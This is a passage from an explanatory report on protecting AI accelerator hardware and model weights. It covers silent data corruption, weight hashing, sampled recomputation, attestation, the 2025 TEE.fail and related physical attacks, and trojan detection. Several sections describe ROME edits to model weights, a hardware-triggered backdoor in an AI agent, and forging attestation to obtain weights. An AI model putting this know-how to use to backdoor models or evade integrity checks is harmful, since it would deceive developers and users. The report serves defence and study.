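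No software patch fully fixes the problem. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a research computing network, NVIDIA advises using error correction and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most.

Frontier accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, and neither Toronto study found any bit flips in it. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the memory is immune. According to the 2025 paper, the error correction built into such memory could hide single flips and could still fail if several occurred together.

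### Wrong results without a warning

If three bits flip in the same block, error correction may change the data to a different wrong value and report nothing. This is a form of silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without signalling an error. Manufacturing defects and wear also cause silent data corruption without an attacker, often in a chip's arithmetic circuits, which memory error correction does not cover.

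Google engineers reported in *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines miscalculated in this way. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 training run to silent data corruption. As a yearly rate per GPU, that is

6 ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.0025

or about 250 cases a year in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Meta's figure includes only the errors that its engineers traced, so the true rate is probably higher.

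During training, a wrong number from one accelerator can enter every copy of the model, because the accelerators combine their proposed changes to the weights after each step. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for producing such errors. Most of the errors were small, but they sometimes made the training loss, a measure of the model's mistakes, jump suddenly, which attracts attention. They could also leave the model with different weights, and a model whose weights differ only slightly may look normal.

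These natural faults could conceal sabotage. If a cluster has 250 natural faults a year and one deliberate fault that looks the same, the chance that any given fault is deliberate is 1 in 251, or about 0.4%. That is far too low to justify a full investigation each time. The normal response is to replace the part and return the old one to the manufacturer, which would also remove the evidence if the part had been sabotaged.

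An error that appears only with certain data isn't proof of a hardware trojan. Hochschild and colleagues found that natural faults can depend on the data, the temperature and the chip's speed.

An owner has a better chance of recognising sabotage by comparing many cases. Errors would be suspicious if they clustered in machines that one person or workshop had serviced, or if several chips made the same mistake on the same input. To look for such patterns, the owner has to link every error to the machine's repair history and keep some of the faulty parts for examination.

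### Checking the weights in memory

The most direct check for altered weights is to hash them in the GPU's memory and compare the result with a known value. A hash covers every weight, so it would reveal a single flipped bit or a careful edit to one fact, whatever users asked the model.

A hash of the weights in GPU memory usually won't match the published hash of the model's files, because software often converts the weights to another format and divides them among GPUs when loading them. The owner therefore needs a reference hash from a trusted machine that has loaded the model in the same way. At 8 terabytes a second, a program could read all 180 gigabytes of memory in a B200 GPU in about 23 milliseconds. Hashing takes longer, but the owner can check one portion at a time between requests.

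How often the owner checks the weights determines how long altered weights can stay in use. If the owner checks once an hour and the weights change at a random moment, the altered model will answer questions for half an hour on average before the next check.

Security companies are also working on continuous detection. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious program to edit a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupt its answers. They explain that security tools designed for the host processor miss this kind of attack. Their company's sensor links each program that runs on the GPU to the code that launched it, and they are developing a way to detect changes to the weights directly. This work, too, comes from a company selling a product. A sensor that traces GPU programs may also miss changes made by another device, such as a DPU, so it does not replace hashing.

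Hashing cannot show that a chip is calculating correctly and, as with firmware checks, the result is only as reliable as the hardware that computes the hash. Some of the model's working data changes with every request, so it has no fixed value to compare. The weights also change during training, but copies of the model on different machines should still match after each step, so the owner can compare their hashes.

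### Running known test inputs

The owner can test the whole system at once, including the arithmetic, by recording a trusted machine's answers to a set of questions and later comparing them with the answers from the machine under test.

Severe damage shows up almost immediately. Ten randomly chosen test images would be enough to expose the University of Toronto team's damaged model, because a healthy ResNet50 gets about 80% of images right and its chance of getting all ten wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

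A targeted edit is harder to find. A test set without a question about Taiwan or chest pain could easily have missed the changes that Eclypsium made. The owner can improve the test by comparing the numbers behind the answers, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Stojaczyk and Tinoco used an editing method called ROME, which makes a "rank-one" change to a table of weights *W*:

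*W*′ = *W* + *uv*ᵀ

Here *u* and *v* are lists of numbers that the editor chooses. For an input that reaches this table as the list *k*, the output changes by *u*(*v*ᵀ*k*). The editor wants this change to be large for the chosen subject and close to zero for everything else, but it will rarely be exactly zero for other inputs. Unrelated questions may therefore get the same answers with slightly different probabilities, and a precise comparison with the unedited model could reveal the edit.

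Precise comparisons are often unreliable because healthy machines can produce different results for the same calculation. Computers round after each step, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In the 16-bit format described above, (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Different GPU models or software versions may add the same numbers in a different order. The owner must either make every machine use the same order, which can slow the system, or ignore small differences and risk missing a small edit.

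An attacker can also exploit these differences. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes how the security company CertiK demonstrated a backdoor that makes an AI agent take certain actions only on particular hardware. The backdoor is in the weights from the start, so they would pass a hash check. Tests therefore have to run on every type of accelerator that will serve the model.

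### Repeating a sample of computations

An owner can also repeat some of the machine's real work on another machine and compare the results. The Gemini team similarly replayed parts of the model's training to find faulty hardware.

Suppose a machine gets a fraction *e* of its answers wrong, and the owner repeats *n* of them, chosen at random. Each repeat has a probability of 1 − *e* of finding nothing, so if the errors are independent, the chance of catching at least one is:

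1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

| Error rate *e* | Chance with 100 repeats | Chance with 10,000 repeats | Repeats for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1.0% | About 3 million |

For low error rates, a 95% chance of catching an error takes about 3/*e* repeats. If only one machine is faulty, *n* counts only repeats of that machine's work, so a thin sample across a whole cluster reveals little about any one server. It makes sense to concentrate the repeats on machines just back from repair. With up to 25 of these a day, as estimated earlier, running 299 repeats for each would take fewer than 7,500 a day.

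The formula assumes that every repeat has the same chance *e* of revealing an error. This is reasonable for random faults, but not for tampering that responds only to a rare input, as many hardware trojans do. If the sample doesn't include that input, no number of repeats will reveal the tampering.

Sampling real requests is better than sampling invented ones, because any altered answer that reaches a user has some chance of being in the sample. If the owner repeats a fraction *f* of all requests and *k* answers were altered, the chance of catching at least one is:

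1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If the owner repeats a random 1% of requests, a single altered answer has a 1% chance of being discovered, and 69 altered answers would give the owner an even chance of noticing. Random sampling will therefore probably miss a machine that gives one wrong answer at an important moment, though it is good at finding one that is often wrong.

An owner who checks for tampering by repeating requests on a second machine should choose some of those requests by importance. Repeating every high-stakes request doubles the computing those requests need, but it can catch an alteration the first time it changes a high-stakes answer. The two machines need different service histories and preferably different kinds of chip, because two accelerators with the same hardware trojan would give the same wrong answer.

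## What does attestation prove about a machine that has been opened?

A hash of firmware or weights is only as reliable as the hardware that computes it. Attestation reduces this problem by having a small, protected part of the chip compute the hash and sign it with a key that the rest of the machine cannot read. After a repair, a valid attestation is good evidence that a genuine chip has loaded the expected firmware and software, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the machine. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers produced false attestations that passed the standard checks.

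### Identity, measurement and signature

Attestation begins with a unique secret key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacturing to identify it. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2, the GPU's security processor, can use this key. NVIDIA also signs a certificate for the matching public key, so that others can check the GPU's signatures.

Next comes measurement. Before the machine runs a piece of firmware or software, it calculates that code's hash, *m*. Many systems then add the hash to a register, *R*, which software can extend but cannot overwrite:

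R_new = H(R_old || m)

Here H is the hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. Suppose the register starts at zero and the machine loads its firmware and then its operating system. The register first becomes R₁ = H(0 || m₁) and then R₂ = H(R₁ || m₂). Changing the firmware changes R₁ and therefore R₂. Loading the two in the opposite order also changes R₂.

Malicious firmware cannot erase its own measurement, because the machine records the measurement before the firmware runs. The firmware could add more entries, but to restore the expected value it would have to find an input that produces exactly that value. For a 384-bit hash such as SHA-384, this would take about 2³⁸⁴ guesses.

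The final value summarises the whole start-up, but a verifier cannot tell from it which piece changed, so machines usually also keep a log of the separate measurements. The verifier recalculates the register from the log and, if the result matches the signed value, compares each entry with its expected value. NVIDIA's GPUs list their measurements separately. Gu and colleagues describe a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as firmware or settings.

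An old report still has a valid signature, so someone could save one from before the tampering and send it again afterward. To prevent this, the verifier chooses a new random number, or nonce, for each check, and the chip must include it in the report. Intel's guide to Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), its technology for confidential virtual machines, lists a matching nonce among the things a verifier can check.

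The chip then signs the measurements and the nonce. An NVIDIA GPU derives its signing key from the burnt-in secret and measurements of particular firmware, so changing that firmware changes the key. A chain of five certificates links the signing key to the GPU's identity and then to NVIDIA. The verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the others.

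Finally, the verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of reference values for that driver and firmware and compares them with the measurements in the report. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. NVIDIA can supply values only for its own code, so an AI developer has to calculate reference values for its own operating system and software. The developer also has to protect that list from the people whose work the list is used to check.

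### From one chip to a whole server

The host processor and each GPU in an AI server produce separate reports. For a confidential virtual machine on an Intel server, a developer can combine them like this:

1. The virtual machine asks the host processor for a report on itself.
2. A separate protected program checks that the report came from the same server and signs it. Intel calls the signed version a quote.
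3. Software inside the virtual machine requests a report from each GPU and checks it against NVIDIA's reference values.
4. The remote verifier checks the quote. Its measurements cover the software that checked the GPUs, so the verifier can tell whether that software was the approved version.
5. The developer's key server releases the key that decrypts the model weights.

The quote can also contain a public key created inside the virtual machine. The key server encrypts its reply with that key, so only the virtual machine can read it.

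Newer GPUs can work together inside one confidential virtual machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a confidential virtual machine with eight B200 GPUs and encrypted the traffic between them. Running a model was 1–3% slower when they configured the software well and 30–40% slower when it was configured poorly. Training on the eight GPUs was 10–13% slower. They did not measure security or traffic between servers.

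The slowdown is therefore a weak reason to leave confidential computing off when a company is serving a model to users, but a stronger one during training. If the same slowdown applied to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the developer would lose the work of 10,000 to 13,000 of them.

Someone who can forge the host processor's quote can undermine the GPU's attestation without breaking into the GPU. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in the expected state, but not which server it is in. The verifier relies on the virtual machine's software to link the GPU to the server, and on the host processor's quote to identify that software.

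### When a server comes back from repair

Attestation can tell an owner quite a lot about some repairs and nothing about others.

| Repair | Identities | Measurements | What readmission requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a GPU | One new GPU identity | Unchanged if the firmware version is the same | The owner approves the new GPU and removes the old one from its list |
| Replacing a host processor | New processor identity | Usually unchanged | On Intel servers, new registration with Intel, then the owner's approval |
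| Replacing the main board | Chips that move to the new board keep theirs, but the server may need new shared keys | May change with the board's firmware | Probably new registration on Intel servers, then the owner's approval |
| Updating firmware | Chip identities stay the same, but signing keys may change | New values for the updated parts | The owner approves the new reference values |
| Replacing a cable, fan or power unit | Unchanged | Unchanged | A check of the part itself, because attestation adds nothing |

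Intel requires a new registration after someone adds or swaps a processor, wipes the memory that holds the server's shared keys, or resets the server to its factory state. Some firmware security updates also require one. The server sends Intel an encrypted description of its processors, and if they are genuine, Intel issues a new certificate. This process can be fully automatic. Intel does not know whether the owner ordered the repair, so the certificate does not mean that the repair was approved.

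Suppose a server has two host processors and eight GPUs, and one GPU fails. Before the repair, the owner sets its key server to stop releasing weights to this machine. The technician replaces the GPU, and the server restarts. Both processors and seven GPUs have the same identities as before, and the eighth GPU has a new one. The new GPU's certificates show that NVIDIA made it, and its measurements match the reference values.

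A system that accepts any genuine GPU would readmit the server even if the technician had fitted a GPU other than the one the owner supplied. A more careful owner has someone other than the technician compare the new identity with the work order and the record of the spare part. That person then adds the new GPU to the approved list and removes the old one, so that nobody can reinstall the failed GPU unnoticed. If two GPUs have new identities but the work order mentions only one, the server stays out of service until someone finds out why.

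This kind of check would be very good at catching unauthorised swaps of processors and GPUs. It works best if the owner does not update firmware during the same visit, because a reviewer then has fewer legitimate changes to sort through. The extra work is modest at the repair rates estimated earlier.

Someone outside the company who wants to verify its hardware needs a separate approved list. Otherwise, the owner could approve its own altered machines.

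### What a valid report leaves open

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, explains that attestation identifies code but does not show that the code is correct. If the approved software contains a backdoor, the reference value will match the backdoored version. A verifier can reject old versions with known flaws, but it cannot screen for flaws that nobody has found.

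Attestation also assumes that the circuitry has not been tampered with. A hardware trojan can leave the firmware's hash and the signing key unchanged, so an accelerator with a trojan could produce the same report as one without. Asad and colleagues list AMD's manufacturing, key management and security firmware among what a customer has to trust. Researchers have already combined several firmware flaws on the first processors with SEV-SNP to extract the secret behind the signing key, which let them forge reports.

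An attacker can sometimes forge attestation without physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 software-only attack on AMD servers that lets a malicious cloud operator read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation.

Some systems also leave things out of their measurements. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses this technology, gives an example from Google's cloud. The host supplies configuration tables that contain code, but Google publishes no signed reference values for them, so a customer could check the firmware carefully and still miss a change to the tables.

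Most measurements also describe what the machine loaded, not what happened afterwards. Eclypsium changed a model's weights after they had passed their checks, and a report on the loaded software would not have recorded the change. Confidential computing should block the route Eclypsium used, because it keeps other devices from writing to protected memory. The encryption and access controls would then provide the protection, and attestation would confirm only that they were on.

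A standard report also doesn't show where a machine is or who controls it. The Ritual employee writes that someone could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. This mattered less when a valid report seemed to rule out physical tampering.

### The 2025 physical tests

In September and October 2025, two groups of researchers published three tests in which they used cheap equipment and physical access to defeat the memory protections of server processors. Some of the tests used Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

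| Test | Equipment cost | Technologies affected | Processors affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Third-generation Intel Xeon; AMD servers with SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Third-generation Intel Xeon |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 |

The Intel generations come from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). The TEE.fail researchers ran their own tests on fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems and concluded that the results affected nearly every server processor sold with this kind of protection.

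Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster*, a conference summary of TEE.fail, that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They spent less than $1,000 and argue that hobbyists could do the same. In RAND's terms, equipment that only a crime group or a state could afford is now within an amateur's budget. An amateur would still need to get into the data centre, where a technician already works. KU Leuven, one of the universities behind Battering RAM, names data centre maintenance staff among those who could provide the necessary access.

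Physical access alone was not always enough for these attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) describes the Battering RAM attacker as privileged, meaning the attacker also controls the server's system software, and the TEE.fail attack required similar control. An owner can therefore make these attacks harder by denying administrator rights to the people who open machines.

TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from Intel servers that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, which let them sign false attestation reports for software running with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from software inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, even though AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the host's software. That feature does not stop someone with physical access to the memory traffic.

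The researchers then falsified attestation for GPU work by presenting a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if it came from a GPU in their own. They ran the work without any protection, but a customer who did the usual checks would have believed that a protected GPU was doing it. The researchers did not need to extract the GPU's key, because they had already defeated the host processor's part of the check.

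The underlying weakness is that the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted version. An observer who cannot decrypt the data can still recognise repeated values and work out some secrets from the pattern. Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from an earlier Intel design for personal computers, which lacked this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version supports up to a terabyte.

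These tests extracted keys rather than model weights, but a key can help a thief get the weights. WireTap describes using a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and obtain the secret that protected the network's data. An AI developer's key server would be vulnerable in the same way if it released weights to any machine with a valid report. A thief could also use an extracted key long after leaving the building, without returning to the server.

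According to The Hacker News (2025), nobody had found evidence of real attacks using TEE.fail when it became public. But Chuang and colleagues' results make a valid attestation report much weaker evidence if an untrusted person has had access to the machine while it was running, or could have left something inside it.

### Whose job is physical security?

Intel and AMD both say these attacks are out of scope, meaning their products do not claim to stop them. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier position on physical attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reports that, after WireTap, Intel recommended running servers in secure buildings and using cloud providers with independent physical security. AMD planned no fix for Battering RAM or, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), for TEE.fail.

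Asad and colleagues defend the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model, arguing that the 2025 tests "confirm rather than refute" it. SEV-SNP is meant to protect a virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software that runs it, and from anyone who controls that software. It relies on whoever hosts the machine to prevent physical attacks. The same cloud company usually hosts the machine and controls the hypervisor, so the customer trusts the company to guard the building but not to run the software.

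That division makes some sense, because an attack on a cloud provider's software can reach far more customers than a physical one. The Ritual employee's post also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks removing the host from the trust boundary entirely is a bad idea. Glaze sees the real purpose of confidential computing as making it too expensive for anyone to force a provider to hand over customers' data.

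The opposing argument is that customers expected more. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a technology that can keep the cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes. The provider has physical access to every server it owns. KU Leuven likewise says the technology is meant to protect data even from the provider, but does not fully do so. An Ars Technica article that Georgia Tech quotes blames "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among the large and small companies that use it.

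Specialists' descriptions support this complaint. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid listed "someone with physical access" among the people who could read an unprotected model, and said that confidential computing closes the gap. That same month, Asad and two other colleagues at the same company wrote the guide that puts physical attacks outside the threat model. Gu and colleagues exclude some physical attacks, but only sophisticated ones. Customers can hardly be expected to know the technology's limits when specialists describe them so differently.

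As the vendors say, their technical documents excluded these attacks, and no security product can cover everything. But the critics are right that many customers were relying on confidential computing to stop them. A developer should treat it as strong protection against remote attackers and dishonest system administrators, but should not rely on it against someone who can work on a server's hardware.

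AMD's threat model, as Asad and colleagues describe it, is also hard to apply to maintenance. Under the model, the customer need not trust technicians who have access to hardware that is switched off, but attacks on a running machine are out of scope. A technician might install something while the server is off that only starts working when the server is on, so a single repair visit can be both in scope and out of scope.

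A company may still fix an attack that it calls "out of scope". In *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave an earlier memory attack, BadRAM, an official vulnerability number and a medium severity rating. AMD's firmware now checks for that problem at start-up and reports the result in the attestation. In August 2026, AMD disclosed another attack in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. This attack also needed physical access and fell outside the threat model, but AMD had already released firmware fixes for the affected server processors. AMD seems willing to fix physical attacks when a firmware update is enough. The 2025 tests exploited the design of the memory encryption, and fixing that requires new hardware.

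### Tying a machine to its owner

Until that hardware exists, a verifier can ask for evidence that the machine belongs to an organisation the verifier trusts. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simple way to provide this evidence. Each processor has a unique number, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificates. When the organisation installs a machine, it checks this number and signs a certificate for the machine.

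A verifier carries out the normal attestation, then checks the organisation's certificate and compares the number in it with the one from the attestation. An attacker who copies the organisation's public certificate and presents a report from a different machine will fail, because the numbers do not match. The comparison detects this even if the attacker has extracted a signing key from that other machine, since the manufacturer's certificates tie the key to the processor it came from.

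In Sakurai's tests, the additional check took about five milliseconds. It works with Intel and AMD processors. It is also designed for Arm's technology, but Sakurai used an emulator for Arm because no production hardware was available. The organisation can revoke a certificate itself, which may be faster than waiting for the manufacturer to do it.

However, TEE Anchor does not protect against a corrupt technician. Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's own machines and leaves physical security to the organisation. If someone extracted a key from an approved machine, reports signed with that key would carry an approved number and pass the check until the organisation revoked the certificate.

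Intel's similar draft proposal, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), defines a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. It covers only Intel servers, but it would be very useful after a repair because a factory reset gives the server a new identity, so every earlier statement about that server stops matching.

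Bronk and colleagues recommend a reset when a server changes owner. A cautious developer could also reset a server after each repair that exposed its processors or memory. The developer would withdraw the old statement before the work, inspect and reset the server afterwards, register it with Intel again, and then sign a new statement. A key extracted before the reset would no longer match an approved server. The reset would not remove an implant, so the developer would have to inspect the server before resetting it.

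The draft has no way to revoke one server's statement directly and relies mainly on expiry dates. Intel's tool sets the expiry at five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods. At the higher of the repair rates estimated earlier, technicians would open the average server nearly four times in five years. An owner that kept the default and did not reset its servers would be relying on a statement older than several of the repairs.

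AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that ties a report to the provider, but Sakurai interprets AMD's documents to mean that other organisations cannot use it. An AI company with its own AMD servers would therefore need something like TEE Anchor.

### Proving that a machine is in a guarded building

A statement of ownership is useful only if the owner keeps its machines somewhere secure. According to the Ritual employee's post, Amazon and Microsoft already added their own signatures to attestations. Google did not do so for its ordinary confidential virtual machines, although it was reportedly working on it. Smaller hosting companies had nothing comparable.

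Another proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, links the processor's report to a separate security chip, or a software version of one, that the cloud provider has certified. Sakurai objects that this adds a component with its own vulnerabilities and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds per report. The delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks between restarts, but the extra component is a fair concern, especially if it is a separate part that a technician could replace.

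In Proof of Cloud, members of an alliance inspect machines in person and record which processors are in which building. Sakurai mentions tamper-evident radio tags and a majority vote among members as further requirements. Only the inspections were in use when the Ritual employee's post appeared, and the employee argued that inspecting every processor does not scale.

That may be true for a loose network of small operators, but a frontier cluster is different. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with eight per server has 12,500 servers. If each inspection took ten minutes, inspecting them all would take about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person, which is little labor for a cluster that size. Keeping the record accurate would be harder, because every repair could make an entry out of date.

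Blockchain companies have stopped relying on attestation alone. According to the Ritual employee's post, every affected network that published a response to the 2025 tests either already had further controls on who could join or added some. Chuang and colleagues recommend keeping a list of individual processors known to be in secure places and sending secrets only to those.

Proof of location helps most against someone who runs a machine in a private laboratory and pretends it belongs to a cloud provider. It helps much less against a technician, who works on the right machine in the right building. For a developer worried about its own service staff, a list of approved processors is useful mainly because it limits which stolen keys would work and lets the developer remove a machine from the list during a repair.

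### Changing memory encryption

A lasting repair would change how processors encrypt memory. If the encryption included a counter that went up with every write, the same data would encrypt differently each time it was written, and an observer could no longer recognise repeated values. The processor would have to store and protect the counters too. Processors usually handle memory in blocks of 64 bytes, so an eight-byte counter for every block would use an eighth of the memory, or 125 gigabytes in a server with a terabyte. Designers can make counters smaller or share them between blocks, but reading and checking them still slows the machine. Sakurai says performance was part of the reason Intel discontinued the earlier design.

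Some Intel processors already have an optional mode that stores a 28-bit check value with each block of memory (Intel, 2026). The processor calculates the value with a secret key when it writes the block and checks it when it reads the block back. A random change to the data would have about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing. This protects against someone who alters memory, but not against someone who only watches it, because the encryption is still deterministic.

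The check values also take up space that the memory would otherwise use for error correction, which Intel warns makes the memory less reliable. An AI developer would have to choose between better protection from deliberate changes and better protection from ordinary faults, which are much more common.

Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix as of 2026. Chuang and colleagues think more research is needed before encryption can be both safe and fast enough for large memories. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so the servers now in data centres will keep this weakness until their owners replace them.

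## Can testing find tampering that attestation misses?

Attestation covers only what a chip measures and signs. An extra component on a circuit board, or a changed circuit inside a chip, can leave those measurements unchanged. Engineers can look for such changes by measuring the hardware's electrical behaviour or by imaging it. Researchers have found tampering this way in many laboratory experiments, but most of these used small devices and few samples. Nobody appears to have published a trial on a deliberately altered data-centre accelerator board.

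### How side-channel testing works

Attackers use a device's power draw, radio emissions and timing to steal secrets, and a tester can use the same signals to look for tampering. The tester runs the same workload on every device, records a signal such as power draw at thousands of moments, and compares this recording, called a trace, with traces from reference devices.

Unlike a functional test, a side-channel test may catch a hardware trojan that is still inactive, because the added circuit can draw a little power or slightly slow a signal while it monitors for its trigger.

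Two honest devices never produce quite the same trace, since manufacturing leaves small differences between them. The tester therefore has to know how much the reference devices differ from one another. For each moment *i*, let μᵢ be their average reading and σᵢ the standard deviation, which measures the spread. If the device under test gives the reading *x*ᵢ, its deviation is:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ

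Suppose the reference devices average 100 watts at a given moment, with a standard deviation of 2 watts. A device that draws 107 watts has a *z* of 3.5. If the readings follow a normal distribution, an untampered device has a *z* above 3 or below -3 about 0.27% of the time.

One odd reading is still not enough to condemn a device. In a trace of 3,000 readings, about eight from an honest device would go beyond 3 by chance. A simple way to combine the readings is to average their squares:

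*T* = (*z*₁² + *z*₂² + … + *z*ₙ²) ÷ *n*

An honest device scores about 1. The tester calculates *T* for a second group of honest devices and sets the alarm threshold so that, say, only 1% of them exceed it. A lower threshold catches more tampering but causes more false alarms.

These tests depend on untampered reference devices. If every reference has the same implant, a device with that implant will look normal. Even one compromised reference can hide an implant when there are few references. Suppose nine of ten reference boards read almost exactly 100 and the tenth, which has an implant, reads 110. The average is then 101 and the standard deviation about 3.2. Another board with the same implant would have a *z* of (110 − 101) ÷ 3.2, or about 2.8, and would go undetected at a threshold of 3.

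### From chip fingerprints to power screening

Agrawal and colleagues proposed an answer to the reference problem in *Trojan detection using IC fingerprinting* (2007). A tester records traces from a few chips in a batch, then takes those chips apart to confirm that they are clean. The traces become the batch's "fingerprint", and the tester can check the remaining chips against it without damaging them.

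The method struggles with very small changes. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the usual detection limit at trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. On a chip with 100 billion transistors, roughly the scale of a frontier accelerator, the smallest detectable trojan would have 10 to 100 million transistors. King and colleagues' trojan added only 1,341 logic gates, and A2 could be as small as one gate. Measurement has improved in the more than ten years since that limit was published, but the limit would have to fall by orders of magnitude for the method to detect trojans that small in an accelerator.

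Changes in what a device runs are easier to detect. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, tested a microcontroller, a simple processor of the kind used for supporting jobs on many boards. They trained a neural network on 1,600 power traces from genuine firmware and used another 400 to set the threshold for flagging a trace. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the network flagged 93.2% of 2,000 traces from tampered firmware. At 5%, it flagged 97.1%.

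That tampered firmware contained four changes, so the team also tested each one separately. The network flagged nearly every trace from two of them, 53% of traces from a third that altered a single bit of the output, and none from the fourth, a hidden command that the test workload never used. Thummala and colleagues expected the last result and included that case to show that a power test covers only the code that runs during the test.

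These figures need some caution because every trace came from one microcontroller in one session. The 93.2% is a share of traces and provides little evidence of how well the method would work across different devices. All the changes were in firmware, including the one the paper calls a hardware trojan. The result for the hidden command is also odd. The paper calls the performance chance-level but reports a score of 0 on a scale where guessing would give 0.5. Taken literally, 0 means that every tampered trace looked more normal than every untampered one. Something other than the tampering, perhaps drift between recordings, may have affected the scores, and it could have affected the other results too.

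Recording the traces took minutes and left the device working, whereas X-rays or dismantling take hours to days. Thummala and colleagues see the method as a middle tier between basic functional checks and forensic examination, and suggest repeating it in repair depots. However, a change of firmware, clock settings or test equipment can require new reference traces. An AI operator would have to record these for every model of accelerator, and again after many firmware updates.

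Some researchers are trying to find trojans without reference devices. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes a method to look for them in a chip's electromagnetic emissions, but it covers only always-on trojans, which are usually easier to catch.

### Photographing the chip

A more direct method is to photograph a chip's circuits and compare them with its design file. The tester then doesn't need a chip known to be untampered for comparison, but the design file has to be genuine and complete.

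The best public test of this method was a blind one, presented in 2023 in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips made with successively finer manufacturing processes. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, altering a finished chip is difficult, so one team member changed the design files instead so that they no longer matched the chips. The others then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. Each file had ten changes, all of them added or replaced cells, the small standard blocks designers use to build a chip.

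| Process | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. They also raised 517 false alarms, so only about 7% of the 554 flagged cells were real changes. The false alarms made up 0.015% of the 3.4 million cells on the four chips. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the smallest chip a single speck could hide a whole row. The researchers thought that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would help.

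Dorschel and colleagues later explained part of the problem with the finest process. They reanalysed the same images with a better measure of similarity and missed none of the 40 changes. False alarms also fell on three of the four chips, though they rose on the 65-nanometre one. The answers were public by then, so this second search was not blind. Imaging might still miss some trojans, because the original changes were at random positions and a knowledgeable attacker would choose more carefully. Dorschel and colleagues also designed a backdoor for an open-source processor. Inspectors could not have seen it in images of this kind because the cells involved look alike, and better microscopes may not fix that.

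Size is a harder obstacle for AI hardware. The 28-nanometre chip covered just under one square millimetre, while a large GPU chip covers about 800. At the same rate, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to photograph it. A laboratory could use faster microscopes, or several at once, but it would also need sharper images, since frontier accelerators have much smaller features.

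The examination also destroys the chip, because the laboratory must grind and etch away the silicon to expose the lowest layer. Dorschel and colleagues mention two alternatives that leave the chip intact. X-ray imaging at this level of detail has so far required a synchrotron (a large particle accelerator), and infrared imaging cannot show enough detail.

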